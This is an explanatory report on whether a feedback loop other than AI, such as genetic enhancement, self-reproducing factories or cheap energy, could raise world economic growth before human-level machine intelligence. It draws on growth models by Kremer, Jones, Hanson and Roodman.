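# Could a feedback loop other than AI start a new era of faster economic growth before human-level machine intelligence?

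## The question, the thresholds and the candidate loops

Economic growth, the yearly rise in the value of what people produce, has become many times faster at least twice. *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article by the economist Robin Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years after they took up farming. Industry then cut the doubling time of world output to around 15 years.

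Nobody has a settled account of why. In 2014 the researcher Katja Grace led a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong. Her opening post, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, observed that scholars have proposed many causes for the Industrial Revolution, but none that is obviously special enough to have occurred only twice in history. A good explanation would also have to account for the centuries without such a change.

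Economic growth sped up with farming and again with industry, so it may speed up again, and artificial intelligence is the cause most often proposed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about even odds that, by 2100, widespread automation will occur and growth will then accelerate tenfold. But the earlier accelerations did not depend on computers, and some other self-reinforcing process might start a faster era before human-level machine intelligence arrives. Human-level machine intelligence here means machines that can do essentially every task people do, at least as well and as cheaply.

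### Growth rates, growth modes and loops

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at that rate, roughly 70 divided by the percentage. This approximation becomes less accurate at high rates, so the table gives exact figures.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 25 years, if today's is 1 | Where the rate comes up |
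|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 | Output per person in the richest economies since 1900 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 | The world economy in 2026 |
| 9% | 8 years | 8.6 | The lower threshold used below |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 | "Explosive" growth |
| 100% | 1 year | about 34 million | Output doubling annually |

The 2% figure comes from Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which finds no sign that it is rising. The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). India, the fastest-growing major economy, is on course for 7%. No large economy is growing at 9% now.

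A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a characteristic rate, ending when it shifts to a much faster rate. The idea comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fits the history of world output with three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Other writers see one long acceleration instead of separate steps. Holden Karnofsky leans toward this view in *A note on historical economic growth*, though he calls the evidence ambiguous and thinks a further speed-up is plausible either way.

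A feedback loop is a process whose result increases the inputs that produced it. Davidson gives an example many economists use for the distant past, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Machines can also form a loop, since a society with more output can build more machines.

Loops differ in how much they gain on each turn and in how long a turn takes, which is called the cycle time. People who write about growth tend to neglect cycle time, but it is central to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), which calls it the generation time. Ord writes about AI systems that improve AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to other loops. If a loop turns once in a human generation of 25 years, output has to rise 8.6-fold per turn to keep the economy growing at 9% a year, as the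 table shows. Ordinary growth at 3% would double output in that time, so the loop must supply another factor of four. A loop that turns once a year needs to add only about 6% each time. A commenter on *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, a post about successive generations of genetically enhanced people, thought even 12 years was an optimistic estimate of the time a child needs to grow up and become smart enough to improve on the last generation's methods. This long cycle time puts genetic loops at a disadvantage to machine loops. Ord also shows that a loop with a fixed cycle time can never make output approach infinity at a finite date, however quickly its gains grow.

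### What would count as a new era

People who ask whether an invention "would boost growth" may mean any of three things, only one of which is a new growth mode.

The most common is a one-off rise in the level of output. Hanson, writing in IEEE Spectrum, put manufacturing at less than a tenth of American output. If a technique made all manufacturing free, and the freed workers and machines moved to other work, total output would rise by about a ninth, as much as in three and a half years of 3% growth. New uses for the free goods would raise output further, but the gain would still happen only once, and growth would then return to its earlier rate.

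A spurt is a stretch of fast growth that runs out. Recovery from a war or a slump is a spurt, and so is catch-up growth, in which a poorer country adopts methods that richer ones already use. If every poor country did this at once, the world might grow at 9% for some years, but growth would slow as they closed the gap. Spurts and level rises often go together. The economist Charles Jones (2002) describes the standard case, in which a lasting increase in something like research effort speeds up growth for a while before growth returns to its original rate, leaving income permanently higher. Older, "neoclassical" growth models give this result, but in many later models the same increase raises the growth rate permanently.

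The question here concerns a lasting rise in the growth rate, like those that farming and industry brought about. By Hanson's count, output doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so it seems fair to ask for several doublings at a new pace before calling it a lasting growth mode.

This report uses two growth thresholds. The lower one is a doubling of world output in eight years, which means growth of about 9% a year, roughly three times the present rate. The higher one is explosive growth, which Davidson defines as growth of gross world product (the total value of what the world produces in a year) above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu tighten the definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its maximum in all earlier years. If a disaster halved world output and rebuilding then raised it by 40% in a year, only Davidson's definition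 would count this as explosive growth, because output would still be at 70% of its pre-disaster level.

A large enough one-off gain can cross the lower threshold. If background growth is 3% a year, an extra gain of about 58%, spread over eight years, is enough to double output in that time. Twenty years of 9% growth would take a gain that tripled output relative to the same background. A single fast decade would therefore be weak evidence of a new mode. A candidate that only raises the level of output would have to raise it a great deal, and people would have to adopt it quickly, to produce even a spurt. If every firm had gone in one year from having no computers to having the computers, software and habits of 2020, for example, growth that year would have been extremely fast. Firms took decades to make that change, and its effect on world growth is hard to see.

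### Where the question has come up

In an early attempt to answer this question, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked whether one new technology could make the economy grow explosively. In his model, investors fund the most profitable projects first and continue down to the least profitable one they still find worthwhile. The return on that last project determines how fast the economy grows. A technology that improves only the most profitable projects has little effect on growth, because rivals use up the extra profit competing to be first. To raise growth a great deal, a technology must improve the least profitable project that investors fund, which requires improving almost every form of capital.

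Growth is limited by bottlenecks, the inputs that improve more slowly than the others. Hanson gives the example of electricity. Even if it cost almost nothing to generate, the short-term effect on the economy would be minor, since most of what consumers pay covers delivery. He concluded that a single technology was unlikely to bring about fast growth quickly, though all new technologies together might do it in about a century and a half. Ten years later he was more specific about what could. He argued that because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, the innovation to look for is one that could "replace or dramatically improve human labor". He thought replacement by machines was more likely, but "improve" also allows for several of the candidates below.

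In 2020, someone on the forum that had hosted Grace's reading group returned to the question, asking which technologies short of general AI could bring the world economy's doubling time below eight years. The asker wanted to know because some forecasters expect the economy to be growing much faster than today before general AI arrives, which would mean something else must be speeding it up. The asker listed cheap energy, cheap raw materials from asteroids or the sea floor, robots and self-driving cars, 3D printing and specialised AI, but found none of them convincing. Each would be a big deal by ordinary standards, but energy and materials had become far cheaper in the United States over two centuries while American growth rates had hardly changed.

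One respondent argued that looking for a single technology was a mistake, because earlier accelerations came from many improvements that built on one another. The respondent also considered American growth around 1800 a poor yardstick, since settlers were still taking new land. In Britain, growth in output per person rose from about 0.4% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century to 2.4% in the second half of the twentieth. The respondent suggested that computers might now take over mental work piece by piece, as engines took over muscle work. The questioner objected that software had been doing this for seventy years while world growth had, if anything, slowed.

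The other reply proposed fully automating manufacturing, including the building of factories. The asker guessed that machines had already taken over 90% of the factory jobs of fifty years earlier without starting an era of faster growth. This objection is weaker than it looks. Automating 90% of the work makes each remaining worker ten times as productive, but the supply of workers still limits output. Automating the last 10% removes that limit, and factories can then multiply as fast as materials and energy allow. This doesn't show that anyone can automate the last 10% without general AI, which the asker doubted.

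### The candidates

These and related discussions yield seven candidates. Some are loops by nature, and others become loops only under particular conditions.

- Genetic enhancement: parents select or edit embryos for higher intelligence, and the children grow up to improve the methods. The philosopher David Pearce imagines people editing their own genes as well, in a "positive feedback loop of cognitive enhancement".
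- Larger populations: more people have more ideas, which raise output and support more people still, although according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* a population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility.
- Brain implants: devices that connect brains to computers make researchers more capable, among them the researchers who design implants.
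- Self-reproducing factories: automated plants turn out the parts for more automated plants.
- Molecular manufacturing: tiny machines put products together atom by atom, and copies of themselves too.
- Cheap energy: solar panels or fusion plants supply the power to make more panels or plants, which is a loop only so long as energy is what holds production back.
- Better institutions: improved management, schooling or government makes a country richer, and the country spends part of the gain on improving them further.

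### What "other than AI" means

Whole brain emulation counts as AI in this report. It means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Although it starts from biology, it would produce workers that run on computers and can be copied cheaply. Hanson thought it the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. Its economic force would come from copying, and he supposed that the first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands.

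Loops in which AI does part of the work are harder to classify. A sensible test is whether the loop would still run if people did that part. An embryo clinic that uses software to read genomes would carry on with cruder software and more staff, so genetic enhancement counts as a non-AI loop. A factory that can copy itself only because AI systems have replaced its engineers and managers fails the test and is best treated as a borderline case. AI already contributes to growth today. ABC News reported that the IMF thinks the AI boom is making up for some of the damage from expensive oil and gas.

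Grace pointed out in 2014 that "human-level" can mean a machine that matches people at any price, or one that matches them at the cost of hiring a person. This report uses the second definition. Machines could therefore equal people at everything for a time but cost too much to replace them. A boom driven by such machines would technically come before human-level machine intelligence, but it would still be an AI boom.

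Finally, a candidate has to speed up the economy before it speeds up AI. The person who asked this question in 2020 raised this concern about molecular manufacturing. Anyone who could build things atom by atom could build very powerful computers, and would probably use them to create general AI before world output grew by 9% in a single year. The same concern applies to enhanced people, since some of them would surely go into AI research.

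## Growth theory: what a loop must do to change the growth rate

In growth theory's best-studied feedback loop, more people have more ideas, and those ideas support more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wrote this loop as a few short equations, most of which reappear in later arguments about machines.

### Kremer's population loop

Output depends on technology, people and land, and nobody can make more land. If land accounts for a third of production, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, then

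Y = A × P^(2/3)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology and P is population. Doubling the population raises output only 1.6 times, so income per person falls by about a fifth.

Kremer then assumes, following Malthus, that population grows when income is above a certain low level and shrinks when income is below it. Income therefore keeps returning to that level. Income per person is A / P^(1/3), so P must rise with the cube of A for income to stay the same. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the population by about 3% and leaves income per person unchanged.

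The last assumption concerns ideas. A plough costs no more to invent if a million farmers copy it than if ten do. If each person also has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people:

growth rate of A = c × P

Population grows three times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of P = 3c × P

A world with ten times as many people therefore has ten times the population growth rate. When Kremer fitted this relation to estimates of past world population, he found that population grew about half a percent a year for every billion people. An animal population grows at a constant rate when food is unlimited, and more and more slowly when the food supply is fixed. Human population growth could speed up because people kept raising their own food supply.

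Kremer argues that ideas cross borders, so what counts is the number of people in contact with one another. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. This is his reply to the objection that China and India had huge populations but, for a long time, produced little research. He also allows for the possibility that poor people invent less. In that case, population growth caused by something other than better technology, such as a government paying people to have babies, lowers everyone's income and might reduce the total number of inventions. With land's share at a third, the total falls only if a person's chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income. This problem did not arise in the historical loop, because better technology fed the extra people and income stayed the same.

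### How rising incomes cut the loop

Population has to grow three times as fast as technology to hold down income per person. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). If that is about as fast as population can grow, then when technology improves faster than 0.7% a year, population can't grow fast enough to hold income down, and people get richer.

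Richer people have more surviving children when incomes are low, but fewer when incomes are high. The possible reasons Kremer lists include that parents' time, especially women's, becomes more valuable and that families put more into educating each child. Population growth therefore starts to fall when technology is improving faster than ever. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, also built a model in which living standards hardly rise for thousands of years, despite better technology and many more people, and then rise dramatically.

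Davidson dates the break to about 1880. Output still funds machines and research, but it no longer increases the population.

### The growth rate and the size of the economy

One equation covers growth that speeds up, growth that holds steady and growth that slows down. A comment under the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, evidently by Roodman, gives it as

growth rate = s × y^B

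Here y is the size of the economy or the population, s sets the pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Kremer's simple model has B = 1. If B = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If B is above 0, growth is faster than exponential. If B is negative, growth slows as y increases.

When B is above 0, output passes every finite level by a definite date. The amount added each year is dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/(s·y^(1+B)) from today's y upwards. This comes to 1/(B·s·y^B). Since s·y^B is today's growth rate,

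time to blow-up = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

By the same algebra, the growth rate has tripled after two thirds of the time to blow-up and is ten times its initial value after nine tenths. The table assumes an initial growth rate of 3% a year.

| B | Growth reaches 9% | Growth reaches 30% | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after 22 years | after 30 years | after 33 years |
| 0.55 | after 40 years | after 55 years | after 61 years |
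| 0.1 | after 222 years | after 300 years | after 333 years |
| 0 | never | never | never |

The value 0.55 is Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE. Nobody expects infinite output. Ord treats a blow-up date as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

A new era of growth could start without B rising above 0. If some invention tripled s while B stayed at 0, the economy would grow at a steady 9%, which would be a new growth mode. A positive B also doesn't guarantee a new era soon. At B = 0.1, the economy would take more than two centuries to reach the lower threshold.

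### Why better research may raise only the level

Kremer's simple rule for ideas has trouble with the twentieth century. World population more than tripled between 1900 and 1990, yet technology in the leading economies did not improve three times as fast. Charles Jones proposed a more flexible rule, which is now standard:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ

R is research input, the number of researchers adjusted for their ability and equipment, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less because teams often pursue the same discovery. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is higher if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and lower if the easy discoveries have already been made.

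Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ·R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ = 1, the bottom of the fraction is 1 and growth depends only on R. Doubling the research input would then raise the growth rate for good. If φ is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder. Technology can then grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast, which means that

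lasting growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) / (1 − φ)

The long-run growth rate does not depend on the level of R. If a technique multiplies R by m and does nothing else, growth jumps at first, then falls back to its old rate. Technology ends up m^(λ/(1−φ)) times as advanced as it would have been.

Kremer thinks φ cannot be above 1, because growth would then have kept accelerating even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but it did not rise by as much again in the twentieth. He leaves open φ = 1, but most evidence since then points to a lower value. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy that puts λ/(1−φ) at about 0.32.

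With this figure, suppose research input grows by 4% a year, so technology improves by 1.3% a year. Then suppose a new technique doubles every researcher's output overnight (and λ is 1). Technology starts to improve by 2.6% a year, but the rate falls to 1.6% after 25 years and 1.4% after 50. In the long run, the level of technology is 25% higher than it would have been without the technique. That gain is worth a lot of money, but it doesn't start a new era of faster growth.

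To change the lasting growth rate, a loop has to sustain faster growth in research input, R. For better technology to raise output per person by 9% a year, research input must rise about 110-fold every 25 years, assuming that firms add machines to match and capital earns 30% of income. A rough calibration in Kremer's paper puts λ/(1−φ) at 2, in which case research input would only have to slightly more than double every 25 years. But Kremer counted the whole population as research input, and the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population. The lower value of λ/(1−φ) behind the 110-fold figure therefore seems a better guide to what extra or abler researchers would achieve, though a loop that also made ordinary workers more productive would need less growth in research input.

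### When output buys the scarce input

Ideas may have been getting harder to find in the farming era too, and land was scarce, yet growth sped up. It could do so because output bought more people. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition that shows how these forces balance. Let β be the share of production that comes from reproducible inputs, the ones that extra output can buy more of. Growth speeds up if

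β + λ/(1−φ) > 1

(Their notation uses φ for what is 1 − φ here.) To see why, suppose output doubles, and people use it to double both the reproducible inputs and the research input. The extra inputs are worth β doublings of output. The extra research supports λ/(1−φ) doublings of technology without slowing its growth. If the two add up to more than one doubling, the next turn of the loop goes faster.

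One of Kremer's examples is an economy in which labour accounts for 60% of production, capital for 30% and land for 10%. Putting those shares into the condition, with 0.32 for research, gives the following.

| What output can buy | β | β + 0.32 | Does growth speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and machines, as before birth rates fell | 0.9 | 1.22 | Yes |
| Machines only, as in rich countries today | 0.3 | 0.62 | No |
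| Machines that replace people | 0.9 | 1.22 | Yes |

The farming-era figure is uncertain. If land's share were a third, the sum would be 0.99, just short of what acceleration requires, and nobody measured returns to research in that era. Today's figure is far below 1, and even that is too high, because it assumes that research input grows as fast as output. As long as researchers are people, part of any increase in research spending goes to higher salaries rather than more research.

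Machines that replace labour would restore the link between output and labour that falling birth rates broke. This is the core of Davidson's case for explosive growth from AI, in which more output buys more AI systems, which produce more ideas and raise output again. Anything else that let output buy more labour, or a good substitute for it, would do the same. Replacing only some labour might be enough. Reproducible inputs must account for 68% of production to push the sum above 1, so machines would have to take over work that now earns nearly two thirds of all wages, and output would have to be able to buy research. If the remaining work were hard to do without, machines would have to take over more.

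Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a route to fast growth that needs no new ideas. If a machine could do an average worker's job and cost $15,000, and people invested a fifth of output, the economy would grow at a steady 30% a year by building more equipment and more machine workers to use it. Their formula can be adapted to show that the lower threshold, 9% growth, would require a machine worker costing no more than about $45,000 if machines wear out at 5% a year. The machine would have to do the whole job, so even a very cheap robot that did only the easy half would not be enough.

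Some economists think institutions matter more for growth than the supply of labour and ideas, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this should lower confidence in the argument. They also think regulation could hold AI back, though probably only if countries coordinated for a long time. Davidson cites a survey in which every economist thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, until 2100. But the survey did not mention advanced AI, and the economists did not consider themselves specialists in such long-range forecasts. A clear limitation of the models is that no modern economy has ever been able to buy labour the way it buys machines.

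A loop can also run through several fields of research that speed one another up. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) examined when this produces explosive growth. Ord describes the simplest case, a single field in which AI systems research how to make AI systems more efficient. Doubling their efficiency doubles the research they can do on the same computers. Progress explodes if λ is greater than 1 − φ, meaning that each doubling of research supports more than one doubling of efficiency.

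When two fields improve each other, progress speeds up if a doubling in one leads, through the other, to more than one further doubling in the first. Suppose each doubling in the performance of machine tools supports half a doubling in robotics, while each doubling in robotics supports three doublings in machine tools. Each doubling in machine tools then leads to 1.5 more, so both fields speed up, although robotics gains little from each improvement in tools. If each doubling in robotics supported only 1.5 doublings in machine tools, each doubling in machine tools would lead to 0.75 more, and progress would slow down. A candidate that looks weak alone might therefore matter as part of a longer loop, provided the other links are strong.

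### What investors would have to earn

Hanson's 1998 model approaches the question through saving and investment. Its letters are separate from those above:

- g is the growth of consumption per person, and n is population growth, about 1.4% a year when Hanson wrote.
- p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year.
- a is their aversion to risk, about 1. It also determines how much less an extra dollar is worth to people who expect to be richer.
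- s is the share of capital that people devote to making more capital, including skills.
- i is the fraction of a project's return that goes to its investors. The rest goes to other people, for example to firms that copy an invention.
- r is the return investors receive, and q is the total return on the worst project they fund.

Investors require a return of r = p + a·g, because people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save. They receive r = i·q. The economy grows at g + n = s·q. In the fourth equation, q depends on s, because the more people invest, the more they have to turn to projects with lower returns.

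Combining the first two equations gives q = (p + a·g)/i. Putting this into the third gives i·(g + n) = s·(p + a·g), and solving for g,

g = (s·p − i·n) / (i − a·s)

Hanson's appendix gives this line as s·(p − n)/(i − a·s). When a = 1, that expression is the growth rate of the whole economy, not per person. With Hanson's value of i = 0.5, the corrected formula gives these results.

| Saving, s | Growth per person, g | Growth of the economy, g + n | Return to investors, r | Total return on the worst project, q |
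|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2% | 3.4% | 5% | 10% |
| 40% | 5% | 6.4% | 8% | 16% |
| 45% | 13% | 14.4% | 16% | 32% |
| 48% | 37% | 38.4% | 40% | 80% |

The top row describes the world of 1995. Going from there to 13% growth would take only a third more saving, but saving more would not be enough. The least profitable project funded anywhere in the world would also have to return 32% a year instead of 10%. Even a highly profitable new industry would not achieve that unless it also raised the returns on investments such as corner shops, roads and evening classes.

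Fast growth also requires that investment benefits people other than the investors. In the formula, g becomes very large only as s approaches i/a. If investors kept the whole return (i = 1), society would have to put nearly all its capital into making more capital. If projects did net harm to bystanders, so that i was above 1, no amount of saving would be enough. Hanson chose i = 0.5 somewhat arbitrarily, and the growth rate depends heavily on it. With i = 0.6, saving 45% gives growth of 3.4% per person instead of 13%.

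Hanson suggested that the world might reach fast growth in about a century and a half by extrapolating the saving share, which he estimates rose from 7% in 1750 to 34% in 1995. In a comment published with Hanson's article, Nick Bostrom pointed out that only three of the data points were any good, and that people may have saved more because life had become less risky. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was especially problematic, but his conditions for fast growth do not depend on it.

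Bostrom also proposed that superintelligence combined with molecular manufacturing would be broad enough to meet those conditions. Hanson accepted that both could have very wide uses, but was more sceptical that early breakthroughs in either field would quickly lead to advanced ones.

### Bottlenecks

Breadth matters because almost everything people make needs many inputs. In Hanson's example, electricity becomes nearly free. Suppose, for illustration, that a country spends 3% of its income on electricity, and a third of this pays for generating it. Free generation would save 1% of income, or about four months of growth at 3% a year. The cables, substations and repair crews would cost as much as before. Over time, people would find new uses for power and cheaper ways to deliver it, perhaps by generating it closer to home, but this would take years of other investment.

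At first, a cheaper input raises output in proportion to its share of total cost. If other inputs cannot take its place, that share shrinks as the price falls, so each further improvement adds less to output. Hanson's main example is computers: in 1998, hardware was getting cheaper very fast, but training people who understood both computers and the business that wanted to use them was not. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model by Aghion and colleagues in which the same problem limits AI. In that model, growth stays modest even when machines do nearly all the work, because the last few tasks are essential and hard to improve.

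Time can be a bottleneck as well. A factory that designs its products in seconds still has to wait for concrete to set.

### How cycle time changes the result

The equations so far assume that each gain feeds back at once, but in real loops gains feed back in steps. This made little difference for Kremer's loop, because growth of 0.05% a year adds only about 1% over a 25-year generation, but it matters a great deal when growth is 9% a year.

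Ord shows that a growth rule that blows up in finite time in the continuous equation never does so if the cycle time is fixed. For it to blow up, the cycles must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. For example, cycles of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would take two years in total. Chip designers might manage the first few of these reductions, but the time between human generations can't be shortened this way.

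Ord, writing about AI, finds it plausible that a loop would speed up while its cycle time was falling, settle into steady exponential growth once the cycle could get no shorter, and level off much later as improvements ran out. For any loop, the steady phase would be a new growth mode if it covered the whole economy and lasted for several doublings.

### A checklist for the candidates

These results suggest four questions to ask about any candidate loop. Machines that can do all human work are the benchmark, because they make labour reproducible and affect nearly every industry.

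1. Does output buy more of the scarce input? Machines account for about 30% of production, and growth speeds up by itself only if reproducible inputs account for about 68%. Cheaper energy or materials do little for this number. A substitute for labour, or a way for output to produce more and abler people, could do a lot.

2. How broad is the effect? In Hanson's model, growth of 9% for the world economy requires a return of about 21% on the worst project that investors fund, roughly double the figure for 1995. A candidate that transforms one industry, even a large one, is unlikely to come close.

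3. How long is the cycle? The longer it is, the more each turn has to add. To sustain 9% growth, a loop that turns every ten years has to raise output 2.4-fold per turn, against 8.6-fold for one that takes a human generation.

4. How fast do returns diminish? The first turn of a loop says little about the tenth. If a loop adds 100% to output on its first turn, 50% on its second, 25% on its third and so on, output never reaches five times its starting level, however long the loop keeps running.

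## What long-run statistics of world output show

Growth theorists start from a mechanism and work out its effect on the economy. Another approach is to ignore mechanisms and use estimates of world population or output over thousands of years to see how the growth rate has changed. If it has jumped before, it might jump again, whatever the cause.

Scholars estimate ancient world output by multiplying the number of people alive by the income a person needed to survive, which the economic historian Angus Maddison put at $400 a year in 1990 prices. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses this method in a series that starts with 4 million people and $1.6 billion of output in 10,000 BCE and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Until about 1800, growth in this series is mostly population growth. The early population figures rest on a few ancient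 censuses and on guesses about how many people each kind of farming could feed. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

### The population curve that ended in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They took 24 estimates of past world population and fitted this curve to them:

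P = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. In the formula, population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, and because the exponent is almost exactly 1, population doubles each time the years left until then halve. The date was partly a joke, but the formula fit well from 400 CE to 1958. That day has now passed, and the world population is a little over 8 billion.

The curve stayed accurate for longer than one might expect. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual population was about 5.3 billion, but 27 billion for 2020, more than three times the actual population.

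Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, worked out when the world left the curve. On a curve of this kind the growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), so one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero on doomsday, at t = 2026.87. They merged many sources into 206 smoothed estimates of world population since 10,000 BCE and plotted one divided by the growth rate. The plot follows a straight line towards 2026 from about 1680, with some disturbances before 1790, and then turns upwards around 1966. In 1968 population was growing by 2.1% a year, faster than the 1.7% implied by the curve, so the number of people stayed close to the curve for another quarter of a century after growth began to slow.

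Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues suggest that people became aware of limits on energy and pollution, and that the culture changed in the late 1960s, but they do not test either idea. Falling birth rates are a more direct explanation. Women worldwide had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. The curve fitted well for nearly three centuries, with no sign that it would fail, while more output led to more people. It failed once richer parents chose smaller families.

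### Hanson's three modes

Hanson's study of growth modes, which he revised in 2000, uses output instead of population. He took a series by the economist Brad DeLong and replaced its oldest population figures with newer estimates, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years. A curve like von Foerster's misses these points by 10% on average and reaches infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponential modes fits better, with an average error of 1.7%.

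| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The speed-up for hunting is measured against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson treats that growth as the mode before humans.

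The model estimates a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, although world output has never doubled that fast. In the model, farming replaced hunting abruptly, but industry is replacing farming so gradually that the transition was only half complete in 2020. The doubling time of about 15 years that Hanson observed would therefore keep falling toward 6.3 years as the transition continued.

He then supposed that another mode will come and will grow faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table. Output would then double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the leading mode's growth, instead of total output, gives 2067 or 2075.

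The forecast of weeks also depends on the choice of model. Hanson tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. This version splits the industrial change into two smaller steps, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, though he could not say what the 58-year mode was. It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Even a four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, far above the lower threshold of 9%.

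Twenty-five years of new data count against the version he preferred. In his formula, the growth rate halfway through a transition is the average of the old and new rates. For 2020 this gives nearly 6% a year, about twice the rate at which the world economy actually grows.

Hanson's forecast comes from three ratios, and the calculations don't involve computers, genes or factories. He mentions computers that could replace most workers, and nanotechnology, to show that such fast growth is at least imaginable, but the forecast would be the same if neither technology existed.

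### One accelerating trend

Kremer treated the past as a single trend. He estimated how strongly the population growth rate between each pair of dates in his series depended on the population at the start. The exponent B in the growth equation (growth rate = s × y^B) measures this dependence. He estimated B at 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another, close to the value implied by von Foerster's curve.

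Kremer's method adds a separate random error to each interval, as if a bad century had no later effects. Roodman objects that when a plague shrinks the economy, it also slows later growth, because growth depends on the economy's size. His model therefore has random shocks arrive continuously, each affecting all later output, and uses mathematics that economists developed to price stock options. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it to a preprint archive in 2026.

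Fitting the model to world output since 10,000 BCE gives B = 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so the growth rate doubles each time output rises 3.5-fold. Roodman also ran the model many times from its starting point in 10,000 BCE. In one run the economy took off before 3000 BCE, and in others it had still not done so by 5000 CE. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

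In the model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is exactly right, so it is very weak evidence about the real world. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could surge or collapse. In one simulation where he added natural resources that production depletes, output climbed towards the explosion and then fell to zero.

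### Why the date is 2047 and not 2087

With growth of 3% a year and B = 0.55, the blow-up formula, 1 / (B × growth rate), gives 61 years, or about 2087 counting from now. Roodman's date is forty years earlier because his model uses the growth rate that the whole historical record predicts for an economy of today's size, rather than the current rate. For 2020 the predicted rate is 7%, which gives 26 years, or 2046.

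Davidson points out this problem in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. He started the model from observed growth rates instead. With a starting rate of 3.5%, the average for the world economy over the previous twenty years, the median date for growth of 30% a year moves from 2043 to about 2075. With 2%, the rate in the richest economies, it moves to 2110 or later. The delay is long because the first few doublings of the growth rate are the slowest, and in the original model they have already happened.

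Davidson accepts that his changes may go too far if growth in recent decades has been unusually slow, but the slow period has been long. World output has grown roughly eightfold since 1960, which would have tripled the growth rate if B were 0.55. Instead, growth fell from a peak of about 5% to about 3%.

The predicted date also moves later as newer data are added. With data ending in 2000, Roodman's model gives a median blow-up date of 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moves it to 2047. With DeLong's output figures, also ending in 2000, the median date is 2022. Errors in the ancient data matter much less. Raising or lowering all the figures by their full margin of uncertainty moves the date only to 2043 or 2050.

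Roodman tested how well a single smooth trend describes the industrial era by fitting the model to the data before each date and calculating how likely the next output figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and every figure since 1990 has been low relative to them. The model therefore underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century and overpredicts it in recent decades, as one would expect if something sped growth up and later stopped doing so.

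Roodman gives a good reason not to take steady growth for granted. In his equations, growth almost never settles at a constant rate if output feeds back into every input. Economists usually get a constant rate by assuming that some input, such as technology or population, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Population is the most natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed.

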